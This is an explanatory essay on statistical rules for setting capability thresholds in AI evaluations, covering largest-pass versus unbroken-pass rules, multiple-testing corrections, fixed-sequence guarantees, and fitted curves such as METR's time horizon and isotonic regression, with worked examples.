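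Even the claim that quantum computers have factored 21 is doubtful. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, knew of no experiment that had done so without using something equivalent to the answer. Gidney's circuit for 21 needs 2,405 entangling gates, the operations that link two qubits, while the 2001 circuit for 15 needed 21. That is about 115 times as many gates for a number 40% larger. Most of the multiplications for 15 are by 1 and require no work. The biggest saving, about twentyfold, comes from the only other multiplication that takes substantial work, which needs just two conditional swaps of qubits. So 15 is itself an easy instance, though nobody chose it to mislead.

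### A prize for the largest pass

In 2025 the company Project Eleven offered one bitcoin to whoever could use a quantum computer to "break the largest ECC key possible", as The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Contest Offers 1 Bitcoin for Cracking Encryption With Shor’s Algorithm* (2025) reported. ECC, or elliptic curve cryptography, protects Bitcoin wallets with 256-bit keys, but the contest supplied keys of 1 to 25 bits. Giancarlo Lelli won the prize for a 15-bit key. The programmer Yuval Adam later replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's code with a random number generator. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the code still recovered the key in a comparable number of attempts.

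The program collects many outputs from the quantum computer, turns them into candidate keys, and checks the candidates on an ordinary computer until one fits. A 15-bit key has about 32,768 possible values, so a random guess has a 1/32,768 chance of being right. By the retry formula, the chance that at least one of 100,000 random guesses is right is 1 − (1 − 1/32,768)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. For a 256-bit key, the chance would be practically zero.

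Gidney (2026), in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, had warned the organizers beforehand that luck would far outweigh anything the quantum computer contributed. The winning circuit looked correct to Gidney, who thought this made the problem more insidious, since a real success would also show a correct circuit followed by a correct answer. The missing step was a control to check that the method fails when it should. The organizers later accepted the criticism. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent control is to run random or constant answers through the same scoring and retry rules and see which sizes pass.

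### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is a stricter test at each size. The chance of at least one false pass is at most the sum of the separate chances qᵢ, even when the trials at different sizes are not independent, as when the same questions recur at every length. To keep the overall chance at or below 5% on a grid of 20 sizes, the Bonferroni correction therefore limits the chance at each size to 5%/20 = 0.25%, even for a size whose true rate is only just below the bar. With a bar of one half and 20 trials, the model must then get 17 right instead of 10. With ten trials it must get all ten right, and with eight or fewer even a perfect score is not enough.

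With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, the model will often fail at sizes where it has real ability. At a size where its true success rate is 0.8, it passes only 41% of the time, so the threshold will often come out too low. With 100 trials the pass mark is 65, which the model would almost always reach, but that is five times the work.

Holm's method controls the same overall error as Bonferroni and never passes fewer sizes. It ranks the sizes from the strongest evidence to the weakest, tests the strongest at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The gain here is small, because with 20 trials per size the pass mark drops from 17 to 16 only after 12 sizes have passed. An evaluator who tests the sizes in a fixed order from the smallest up, and stops at the first failure, can test each at the full 5%, but this is the unbroken-pass rule.

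Rerunning only the largest passing size takes far fewer trials than adding trials at every size. In the example with ten trials per size, suppose the evaluator runs ten new trials at the largest passing size and, if that size fails, moves down to the next passing size and repeats the test. A size above the limit now has to pass twice, which happens with probability 0.033² = 0.0011. Over ten sizes, the chance of accepting a false pass drops from 28% to about 1%. Doubling the trials at all ten sizes would take 100 more trials and leave a 3% chance. Confirmation helps less with near misses, since a size with a true rate of 0.45 passes a second run of ten about half the time, but those errors are usually small. It also rejects some real passes, since a size with a true rate of 0.6 fails its second run about 17% of the time.

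If the instances are easy, a stricter test or a second run doesn't help, so someone has to draw them at random. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose that a third party multiply two random primes of 64 or 128 bits, discard the primes and hand over only the product. The experimenters must not transform the problem on an ordinary computer first, and they must succeed on ten different numbers. With one attempt per number, a machine that succeeds 90% of the time would factor all ten only 35% of the time.

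*Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) presents elliptic curve key challenges at 20 sizes from 6 to 256 bits. A fixed public procedure generates each challenge from the words "Quantum" and "Challenge", so nobody chose a secret key and nobody can swap in an easier instance later. But there is only one instance per size, and a lucky guess could still solve the smallest ones, since the 6-bit challenge has just 30 possible answers.

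### What a confirmed success is worth

Despite these problems, the largest-pass threshold is the right number for judging whether a system can do something at all. The classical factoring records are a good example. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) describes how a French and American team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a set of challenge numbers of many sizes published in 1991. The work took about 2,700 years of computing time on powerful processor cores. Cryptographers use such records to decide how long keys should be. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the team could also factor every smaller challenge number, because one success shows that a key of that size can be broken. Anyone can check the result with a single multiplication.

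Repeated failures can't prove that a model is unable to solve a question. Kim and colleagues count a question as beyond a model if all of 256 attempts fail, which shows with 95% confidence that the success probability is below about 0.012. Five failures in a row show only that it is below about 0.45. Kim and colleagues also found that a model can succeed more often without becoming able to solve more problems. Reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's score on a set of math problems from 62.6% to 74.8%, but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts.

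A single success multiplies the odds that the ability is real by the chance of success with the ability divided by the chance without it. For a question with four options, that ratio is at most 4. For a single guess at a 15-bit key it could be as high as 32,768, but if the program may check 100,000 guesses it is at most 1.05. The chance of guessing the factors of RSA-250 is negligible, so one success there is enough to show the ability.

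Retesting on fresh trials guards against lucky passes, but not against passes that come from a habit of giving an answer that happens to be right. OLMo 2-32B often answers 14 when it miscounts a list, so it would very probably pass at 14 items again on new lists.

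## How much can one failure lower the threshold when every smaller size must pass?

A lucky pass far above the true limit doesn't affect the unbroken-pass threshold, because every smaller tested size must also pass. In the earlier example, with five trials per size and a true success rate of 0.2 at each of the ten sizes above the limit, the largest-pass threshold is too high 45% of the time. The unbroken-pass threshold is too high only if the first of those ten sizes passes, which happens 5.8% of the time. Its average overshoot is about 0.06 sizes, compared with 2.7 for the largest-pass threshold.

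A *false failure* is a size that fails by chance although its true success rate meets the bar. A single false failure cuts the threshold to the size just below it, however well the model does at larger sizes, so bad luck at a small size can lower the threshold a great deal.

Let qᵢ again be the chance that the model passes at size sᵢ. If the results at different sizes are independent, then:

chance of passing the first k sizes = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

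Suppose a model has a true success rate of 0.9 at each of ten sizes, and the bar is 80%. With five trials per size, it needs at least four successes to pass a size, which happens with probability 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.919. It passes all ten sizes with probability 0.919¹⁰ = 0.43, so the threshold comes out too low more than half the time.

| Trials per size | Successes needed | Chance that one given size passes | Chance that all ten pass | Average shortfall, in sizes |
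|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90.0% | 35% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 91.9% | 43% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 93.0% | 48% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 16 | 95.7% | 64% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 40 | 99.1% | 91% | 0.5 |

Doubling the trials from five to ten hardly helps, and some numbers of trials in between are much worse. With nine trials, 80% would be 7.2 successes, so the model needs eight, and its chance of passing all ten sizes drops to 8%. With four trials, it needs a perfect score at every size and does so 1.5% of the time. When no whole number of successes equals exactly 80%, rounding up makes false passes rarer but false failures more common.

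A flat rate of 0.9 is a simplification here too. Suppose the true rate falls in equal steps from 0.98 at the smallest size to 0.80 at the tenth, with ten trials at each size. All ten sizes pass only 26% of the time, because the rates at the last few are close to the pass mark. Most of the errors are small, though. The threshold falls seven or more sizes short in 6% of runs, compared with 25% at the flat rate. The unbroken-pass rule lowers the threshold most on a long plateau where the model's success rate is high but not close to perfect.

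The product also assumes that the model's results at different sizes are independent. If the same questions recur at every size, the sizes tend to pass or fail together, so the product underestimates how often the model passes all of them.

### Denser grids

Every extra size tested below the limit is one more chance to fail. With five trials per size, the model with a true rate of 0.9 passes all ten sizes 43% of the time, all 20 sizes 18% of the time and all 40 sizes 3% of the time. This drop occurs even if the range stays the same and the evaluator only tests more sizes within it. The drop is steeper when a fixed number of trials is spread over more sizes. With 500 trials in total, the chance that every size passes is 91% for ten sizes with 50 trials each, 33% for 25 sizes with 20 each, and 3% for 50 sizes with ten each.

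More trials per size can offset a denser grid. An evaluator who goes from ten sizes to 20 needs 65 trials at each size instead of 50 to keep the chance at 91%. Each further doubling of the number of sizes takes about 16 more trials per size. The number of trials needed per size grows only with the logarithm of the number of sizes, because the chance of a false failure shrinks exponentially with the number of trials.

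Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, found the same dependence for a procedure that resembles the largest-pass rule. The procedure chooses a setting for a prediction system from a grid of m settings, along which the system's error doesn't fall steadily. It takes the first setting whose observed error is low enough, whatever happens at later settings. In their counterexample, every setting except the last is truly bad, and the chance that at least one of them looks good by luck grows with m, just as it does for false passes. They prove that with n observations the average error exceeds the target by at most order √(log m / n). With 1,000 observations, doubling the grid from 100 to 200 settings raises their bound on the excess from 0.056 to 0.061.

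The effect of a denser grid on the unbroken-pass threshold is easiest to calculate with a single trial per size, where the threshold is the last size before the first error. If the true success rate is p at every size, the model passes at least the first j sizes with probability pʲ, so the expected number of sizes before the first error is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). At p = 0.96 this is 24, and about half the time the first error comes within 17 sizes. Because this is a count of sizes tested, the threshold depends on how far apart they are. For the same model, the run ends around length 24 on average if the evaluator tests every length, and around 240 if they test every tenth length.

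### The first error in a counting test

Dai and Fan ran into this problem when they showed 205 language models strings of identical items, usually the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. If a model could run with or without written reasoning, they measured it both ways, for 296 measurements in all. Each measurement started at length 1 and went up one item at a time, with one trial per length and a ceiling of 3,000. Only the exact number counted as correct.

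In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some length above its first error. Claude Fable 5, for instance, gave the exact count at every length up to 317 except for a few isolated errors. The unbroken-pass threshold would be just below the first of those errors.

To see how much the first error depends on the grid, Dai and Fan kept only every fifth length of each record. The first error moved up by a median of 4 lengths and a mean of 12, so the shift was modest for a typical model but large for some. Some of this is rounding, since the first error would move up by 2 lengths on average even if a model failed at every length from its first error on. Under the geometric formula, the shift would be much larger on an endless plateau, but these plateaus are short. The median model could count to 50, so even a model with few slips soon reached a length where it always failed.

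The largest-pass threshold would not have been much better. Models that could no longer count accurately often answered with round numbers, which are correct when they happen to match the true count. Each scan also stopped once the breakdown was clear, so the largest exact answer would depend partly on when the scan stopped.

### Fitting the whole record

Dai and Fan instead defined *counting capacity* as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. They assume that the model has one success rate, p₁, up to some length and a lower one, p₂, beyond it, and they look for the cut that makes the observed record most probable. Suppose a cut leaves n₁ trials below it with c₁ successes, and n₂ above it with c₂ successes. The best estimates of the two rates are p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂, and the log-likelihood of the record is:

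ℓ = c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

They calculate this for every cut and take the one with the highest value.

The same method applies to the twelve-size record, which has five trials per size. A cut after size 5 leaves 24 successes in 25 trials below it and 14 in 35 above, for a log-likelihood of −27.8. A cut after size 8 leaves 34 in 40 below and 4 in 20 above, for −26.9, the highest of any cut. A cut after size 11 gives −34.0. The boundary is therefore 8, between the unbroken-pass threshold of 5 and the largest-pass threshold of 11. Under this fit, the failure at size 6 and the pass at size 11 are both attributed to chance.

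Dai and Fan add two requirements. First, the success rate must be above one half in the lower stretch and below one half in the upper stretch. Otherwise, with several hundred trials, a drop from perfect accuracy to 95% would be detected and reported as the limit of the model's ability. Second, two rates must fit better than one by more than the logarithm of the number of trials, a standard penalty for extra parameters from the Bayesian information criterion. In the twelve-size record, the improvement is 12.5 and the penalty is ln 60 = 4.1. In their own records, the improvement typically exceeded the penalty by 40. If it doesn't exceed the penalty, they report a lower bound.

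The fitted boundary barely depends on the grid of lengths. When only every fifth length was kept, the boundary fell by a median of 2, the same drop that rounding down to the nearest remaining length would cause by itself.

They estimated the uncertainty by collecting every cut whose log-likelihood was within a set margin of the best. The textbook margin is 1.92, but a cut can only fall between two tested lengths, and in simulations the interval with that margin contained the true cut 78% to 89% of the time instead of 95%. They therefore simulated 200 records from each fitted model and used them to widen the margin. The adjusted interval contained the true cut 90% to 92% of the time under their stopping rule, and its median width was four lengths. For the twelve-size record, even the interval with the textbook margin contains both 5 and 8, so 60 trials aren't enough to distinguish those two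 boundaries.

The intervals are still too narrow to predict what a second run would give. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first scan gave a capacity of 320 with an interval of 315 to 320, and five rescans gave 370, 370, 370, 407 and 424. This was the most variable of the ten models that Dai and Fan rescanned, although it was the only one they could set to always pick its most probable answer. For the other nine, the standard deviation was 0.7% to 6% of the capacity. But all these rescans began at about 80% of the original capacity or higher, so they could not have found a breakdown at a smaller size. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash that began much lower gave 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394. Dai and Fan conclude that a single scan can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%, and they don't interpret differences of that size between models.

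Those differences are small compared with the range among models, whose capacities span two orders of magnitude. No model counted beyond 627. Turning on reasoning left the median capacity unchanged across 77 models, though it used 224 times as many output tokens in the median case. The choice of symbols mattered more for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs.

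A two-regime fit suits this task because accuracy usually stays near one and then collapses, falling from 80% to 20% over about a tenth of the capacity. It suits Qwen's list counting much less well. For the 13 list lengths in that experiment, the fit puts the boundary at 10 items, with a success rate of 90% up to there and 38% beyond. But the 38% averages over a real alternation, since the model did far better than that at 12 and 14 items and worse at 11, 13 and 15.

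### A guarantee without a correction

The unbroken-pass rule often underrates a model, but it limits the chance of a false claim without the correction, such as Bonferroni's or Holm's, that the largest-pass rule needs. Suppose the evaluator sets the pass mark at each size high enough that a model whose true rate is below the bar reaches it with probability at most α, for example 5% (a level-α test). The evaluator goes through the sizes from smallest to largest and claims nothing beyond the first failure. The chance of claiming any size where the true rate is below the bar is then at most α, however many sizes are on the grid.

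To prove this, let s be the smallest tested size where the true rate is below the bar. If there is no such size, no claim can be false. Claims about sizes smaller than s are all true. The evaluator can claim s or a larger size only if s passes, which happens with probability at most α. Larger sizes add no risk, because the evaluator reaches them only if s has already passed by mistake.

The proof doesn't assume that the sizes are independent or that the true curve only falls. If the model is truly below the bar at size 6 and above it at size 7, s is 6 and the argument is the same.

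Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, credit the result to Maurer, Hothorn and Lehmacher (1995). Westfall and Krishen (2001), in *Optimally weighted, fixed sequence and gatekeeper multiple testing procedures*, derived it from closed testing, a general method that accepts a claim only if the data reject every combination of hypotheses that includes the claim's opposite. Hypotheses in a closed test can carry different weights, and the test becomes a fixed-sequence test in the limit as all the weight moves to the earliest hypothesis not yet rejected. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, brought fixed-sequence testing to machine learning, using it to choose settings that keep a model's error rate below a target.

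Drug trials use fixed sequences of tests when a drug might have several benefits. In its guidance on such trials, the FDA, the US regulator, says the company must specify the order in advance and stop at the first failure. To show the drawback, it gives an example in which the first result is nowhere near significant (p = 0.59) and the second is very strong (p = 0.001). The second result doesn't count, although it would have under Bonferroni.

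For an AI evaluation, the hardest requirement to meet is that each pass be a level-α test. An observed rate at or above the bar is much weaker evidence than passing such a test. With a bar of 80% and 20 trials, a model whose true rate is just below 80% gets the necessary 16 successes about 63% of the time, so the fixed order limits the chance of a false claim only to about 63%. To pass a test at the 5% level, the model must succeed on all 20 trials.

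The next table again takes a capable model with a true rate of 0.9 at ten sizes and compares the two kinds of pass mark:

| Trials per size | Successes for an observed rate of 80% | Chance that all ten pass | Successes for a 5% test | Chance that all ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 64% | 20 | almost zero |
| 50 | 40 | 91% | 45 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 99% | 87 | 27% |
| 200 | 160 | over 99.9% | 170 | 91% |

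The guarantee thus takes about four times as many trials for the same 91% chance. With fewer than 14 trials per size, even a perfect score isn't significant, so an evaluation with five or ten trials per size can't provide the guarantee at this bar. The fixed order still helps by avoiding a Bonferroni correction. With 100 trials, correcting for ten sizes would raise the pass mark from 87 to 91, and the capable model would pass any given size 45% of the time instead of 88%.

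A lower bar requires far fewer trials. To show at the 5% level that the true rate is above one half, the model needs 15 successes out of 20, and a model with a true rate of 0.9 does this at all ten sizes 89% of the time. An evaluator who can run only a few trials per size can therefore be confident in a claim that the model clears a low bar, but not in a claim that it clears a high one.

The theory is weaker when a pass is only an observed rate. An appendix to *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), an earlier paper on choosing settings for prediction systems, proposes a procedure that amounts to the unbroken-pass rule. In terms of success rates, it replaces the rate at each size with the lowest rate at that size or any smaller one, then takes the largest size where this minimum still reaches the bar. The paper proves that the procedure keeps the average error within the target as the number of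 trials grows without limit, but leaves open whether it does so for any finite number.

If the true curve is known to fall, the claims also extend to sizes that nobody tested, because when one size is truly above the bar, every smaller size is too. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) assumes a true curve that moves in only one direction and uses a similar rule, with a confidence bound at each setting in place of an observed rate. *Learn then Test* dropped the assumption, but its guarantee covers only tested settings.

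### Allowing a gap

Since one unlucky size can do so much damage, an evaluator might want a softer rule. One option is to allow a single gap and report the largest passing size before the second failure. Another is to stop only after two failures in a row. (Tests of human memory have their own two-error rules, usually for two errors at the same length.) For the model with a true rate of 0.9 and a bar of 80%, the chance of getting through ten sizes without triggering the stopping rule is:

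| Trials per size | Stop at the first failure | Stop at the second failure | Stop at two failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 81% | 95% |
| 10 | 48% | 85% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 93% | 98% |
| 50 | 91% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Either change helps more than raising the number of trials from five to 20. If the true curve only falls, the increase in false passes is moderate. In the example at the start, with a true rate of 0.2 above the limit, the strict rule set the threshold too high 5.8% of the time. Both softer rules raise this to about 11% because they give the model a second chance above its limit, but that is still far below the 45% under the largest-pass rule.

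Both softer rules give 8 in the twelve-size record and 10 for Qwen's list counting, the same boundaries as the two-regime fit. But the agreement is fragile for Qwen, which got 15 of 20 lists right at 12 items. One more correct answer would have made 12 a pass. Because Qwen also passed at 14, it would then never have failed twice in a row. Stopping at two failures in a row would have given 14, while stopping at the second failure would still have given 10.

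The guarantee also fails for a model that alternates like this. If the model is truly above the bar at even lengths and below it at odd ones, a rule that stops only after two failures in a row may never stop, and each odd length is another chance for a false pass. With ten such lengths, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40%. Since alternation is one of the best-documented forms of a non-monotone curve, this rule seems a poor choice for counting tasks and for arithmetic on long numbers.

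Stopping at the second failure is safer because it fixes the number of chances for a false claim. Lynch and colleagues discuss the general version, which stops at the k-th failure. Before the first false claim, every smaller size where the model is truly below the bar must have failed. The rule permits at most k − 1 such failures, so the first false claim must come at one of the k smallest sizes where the model is truly below the bar. If the evaluator tests every size at level α/k, the chances of a false claim at these k sizes add up to at most α. With one permitted gap, k is 2, so each size is tested at 2.5% instead of 5%.

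The stricter tests can cancel the benefit of allowing one failure. With 100 trials per size and a bar of 80%, the pass mark rises from 87 to 89. The capable model then has only a 15% chance of getting through ten sizes with at most one failure, compared with a 27% chance of passing all ten at the lower mark. With 200 trials per size, the chances are 97% when one failure is allowed and 91% when none is. Allowing one failure helps only if the model is already likely to pass the test at each size.

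Lynch and colleagues were instead concerned with tests whose order may be wrong. They tested 7,680 genes for differences between people with and without HIV, in an order they had estimated from the data. Stopping at the first failure gave 11 discoveries, and stopping only when 5% of the genes had failed gave 20. Size usually predicts difficulty more reliably than their order predicted which genes differed, so an AI evaluation should need to permit far fewer failures.

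Their procedures also control a weaker quantity, the expected share of claims that are false. This lets the evaluator relax the tests as the sequence goes on. With ten sizes and stopping at the first failure, the level can rise from 5% at the first size to 50% at the tenth. That may be reasonable for a list of genes, where one false entry among many does little harm, but a threshold is the last claim in the sequence, where these tests are least strict. The evaluator could instead tolerate a small fixed number of false claims, but this is even less useful, because *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) finds that the natural extension of a fixed sequence to k errors can never test more than the first k hypotheses.

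If the evaluator suspects that a model recovers after a real dip, *Learn then Test* offers a better option. The evaluator chooses several starting sizes in advance, divides α equally among them, and tests upward from each until the first failure, which ends only that run. With starting sizes of 1 and 7, each tested at 2.5%, the evaluator could certify sizes 1 to 5 and sizes 7 to 8 and report both ranges, though this would take many more than five trials per size.

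Rerunning the failed size on new questions is the remedy for an ordinary unlucky failure that takes the fewest extra trials. Suppose the evaluator uses ten trials per size and lets a failed size pass if it succeeds on a second run of ten. The chance that the capable model passes all ten sizes rises from 48% to 95%, with about seven extra trials on average. Running 20 trials at every size would add 100 trials and raise the chance to only 64%. The second run also makes false passes more likely. A size with a true rate of 0.75 passes 77% of the time instead of 53%. If the passes are level-α tests, each of the two runs therefore has to use α/2.

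## Can a fitted curve replace both rules?

Both rules turn each size into a pass or a failure before looking for a threshold, which discards much of the data. At a bar of 60%, three successes out of five count the same as five, and two count the same as none. To get a *fitted threshold*, the evaluator instead fits a curve to the results of every trial and reports the size at which the curve crosses the bar. If the true curve only falls, it crosses the bar once, and a fit of roughly the right shape usually locates that crossing better than either rule. But a fit that can only fall will hide any dip and recovery in the true curve.

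### The logistic curve and METR's time horizon

The best-known fitted threshold in AI evaluation is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The size of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, from one second to 30 hours. For most tasks, they timed professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

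p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the success rate on tasks of size t, and the fit chooses h and β to make the observed results as probable as possible. This is logistic regression on the logarithm of size. The success rate is one half at t = h, and a larger β makes the curve steeper. Setting p(t) equal to the bar b and solving for t gives the fitted threshold:

t = h × ((1 − b)/b)^(1/β)

At a bar of 50% this is h itself, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. At 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

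Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

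For the twelve-size record, the best fit has h = 7.8 and β = 3.7. The curve crosses the 60% bar at 7.0, with a 95% interval of roughly 5.8 to 8.5. This excludes both the unbroken-pass threshold of 5 and the largest-pass threshold of 11, but calculating the interval requires assuming that the true curve is logistic and the trials are independent.

A model's repeated attempts at the same task are often not independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeds on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were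 all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. Eight runs of one task therefore provide less information about the success rate at a given size than runs of eight different tasks would. METR allows for this when it calculates its confidence intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs.

### How much one trial can move the curve

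A success on a large task usually raises the 50% threshold, and a failure on a small task usually lowers the 80% threshold. Each can also move the other threshold in an unexpected direction, because both make the curve shallower. Changing a single trial in the twelve-size record and refitting the logistic curve gives:

| Record | 50% threshold | 60% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
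| One more failure, at size 1 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| One more success, at size 12 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Neither change would affect the two rules at a bar of 60%, since size 1 would still pass and size 12 would still fail. The failure at size 1 has a large effect on the fit because its probability under the original curve is only about one in 1,900. The refitted curve is flatter, which lowers the 80% threshold by more than a full size. The extra success at size 12 also flattens the curve, so it slightly lowers the 80% threshold even though the model did better.

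The same thing happens with real models, on a larger scale. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length and 80% at a longer one. In the twelve-size record, a failure at the easy end hardly moves the 50% threshold, because there are results on both sides of it. The slope mattered much more for Opus 4.6 because its 50% horizon was near the top of METR's range of task lengths, with few longer tasks to constrain the curve.

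A fitted threshold is less vulnerable to a lucky pass at a large size than the largest-pass rule, and less vulnerable to an unlucky failure in the middle than the unbroken-pass rule. But it is sensitive to careless mistakes on very easy tasks, which affect neither rule as long as those sizes still pass. To reduce this sensitivity, METR tried capping the curve slightly below 100%, which makes an occasional failure on a trivial task less improbable under the fit.

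### Isotonic regression on the twelve-size record

Isotonic regression fits a curve that never rises, without assuming a formula for it. It chooses the fitted rates g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ … ≥ gₘ that minimize the sum of nᵢ × (gᵢ − kᵢ/nᵢ)², where kᵢ/nᵢ is the observed success rate at size sᵢ. When each attempt either succeeds or fails, these rates also give the observed results the highest probability possible under any curve that never rises.

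To find the fitted rates, the evaluator goes through the sizes from smallest to largest. Whenever a size has a higher success rate than the one before it, the evaluator pools the two and assigns their combined rate to both. If the pool then has a higher rate than the size or pool before it, the evaluator merges those too.

In the twelve-size record, the first three sizes have a rate of 1.00. The first rise is from 0.80 at size 4 to 1.00 at size 5, so these two pool to 9 successes in 10 trials, or 0.90. Size 6 has a rate of 0.40 and size 7 has 0.80, so they pool to 6 in 10, or 0.60. Size 8 has a rate of 0.80, which is higher than 0.60, so it joins the pool, which now has 10 successes in 15 trials, or 0.67. This is below 0.90, so the pooling stops.

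The rate then falls to 0.20 at size 9 and to zero at size 10, but rises to 0.60 at size 11. Pooling sizes 10 and 11 gives 3 in 10, or 0.30. That is higher than the 0.20 at size 9, so pooling all three gives 4 in 15, or 0.27. Size 12 stays at zero.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
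| Fitted rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The fitted threshold is 8, the largest size with a fitted rate of at least 0.60. The boundary in the two-regime fit is also at 8.

An isotonic threshold always lies between the unbroken-pass threshold and the largest-pass threshold, or equals one of them. Every size up to the unbroken-pass threshold has a rate at or above the bar, and pooling these sizes with larger ones can only raise their average, so their fitted rates stay at or above the bar. Every size above the largest-pass threshold has a rate below the bar, and pooling these sizes with smaller ones can only lower their average, so their fitted rates stay below the bar. The threshold from a curve with a fixed formula can fall outside this range.

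The drawback is that isotonic thresholds move in jumps. If the model had succeeded one fewer time at each of sizes 7 and 8, both sizes would still pass on their own, with three successes out of five. But the pooled success rate for sizes 6 to 8 would fall to 8 in 15, or 0.53, and the threshold would drop from 8 to 5.

### Different bars and different curves

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The critic Gary Marcus objects to the attention given to the longer ones. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that a model near the top of METR's range at 50% still has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. This is a fair warning for anyone who wants to delegate work. But the 80% horizon from a logistic fit is only partly a separate measurement of reliability,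 because the same two parameters, h and β, determine the horizon at every success rate. A mistake about the curve's shape can therefore distort the 80% horizon even if there are many results near it.

The half-life model is an alternative that fits only one number. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success halves with every fixed increase in task length, as it would if an agent had a constant chance of failing at each moment. In that case p(t) = 2^(−t/h), and the 80% horizon is always about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The ratios of four to six in Kwa and colleagues suggest a curve that starts falling earlier and flattens out later.

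Fitting this curve to the twelve-size record as well gives the following thresholds:

| Method | Bar of 50% | Bar of 60% | Bar of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken-pass threshold | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest-pass threshold | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Isotonic fit | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Logistic fit | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Half-life fit | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

The three fits roughly agree at 50%, but at 80% the half-life threshold is about half the logistic one. It is also below the unbroken-pass threshold, although the model succeeded in 24 of its 25 trials at sizes 1 to 5. The half-life curve is a poor choice for this record because the results are about 66 times less probable under it than under the logistic curve. In a real evaluation, it is often harder to tell from the data which curve fits better.

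METR's March note compares a dozen methods on Opus 4.6, including isotonic regression, splines (flexible smooth curves) and curves with thicker tails. The highest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest estimate of the 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Reasonable alternatives to the standard fit mostly lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. METR then tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, but several other methods did almost as well. METR also found that an unintended penalty in its earlier fits had made the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

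Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single spline relating human time to difficulty for all the AI models, and it predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve. The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. With the spline, some models' 50% horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. When a curve is this flat near the bar, a small change in the success rate can move the crossing a long way.

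The choice of curve matters most when the required success rate is very high. If o3's 80% horizon were five times shorter than its 110-minute 50% horizon, its 99% horizon would be about 32 seconds on a logistic curve. On a half-life curve with the same 50% horizon, it would be about 96 seconds. METR says it doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

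### Beyond the largest size tested

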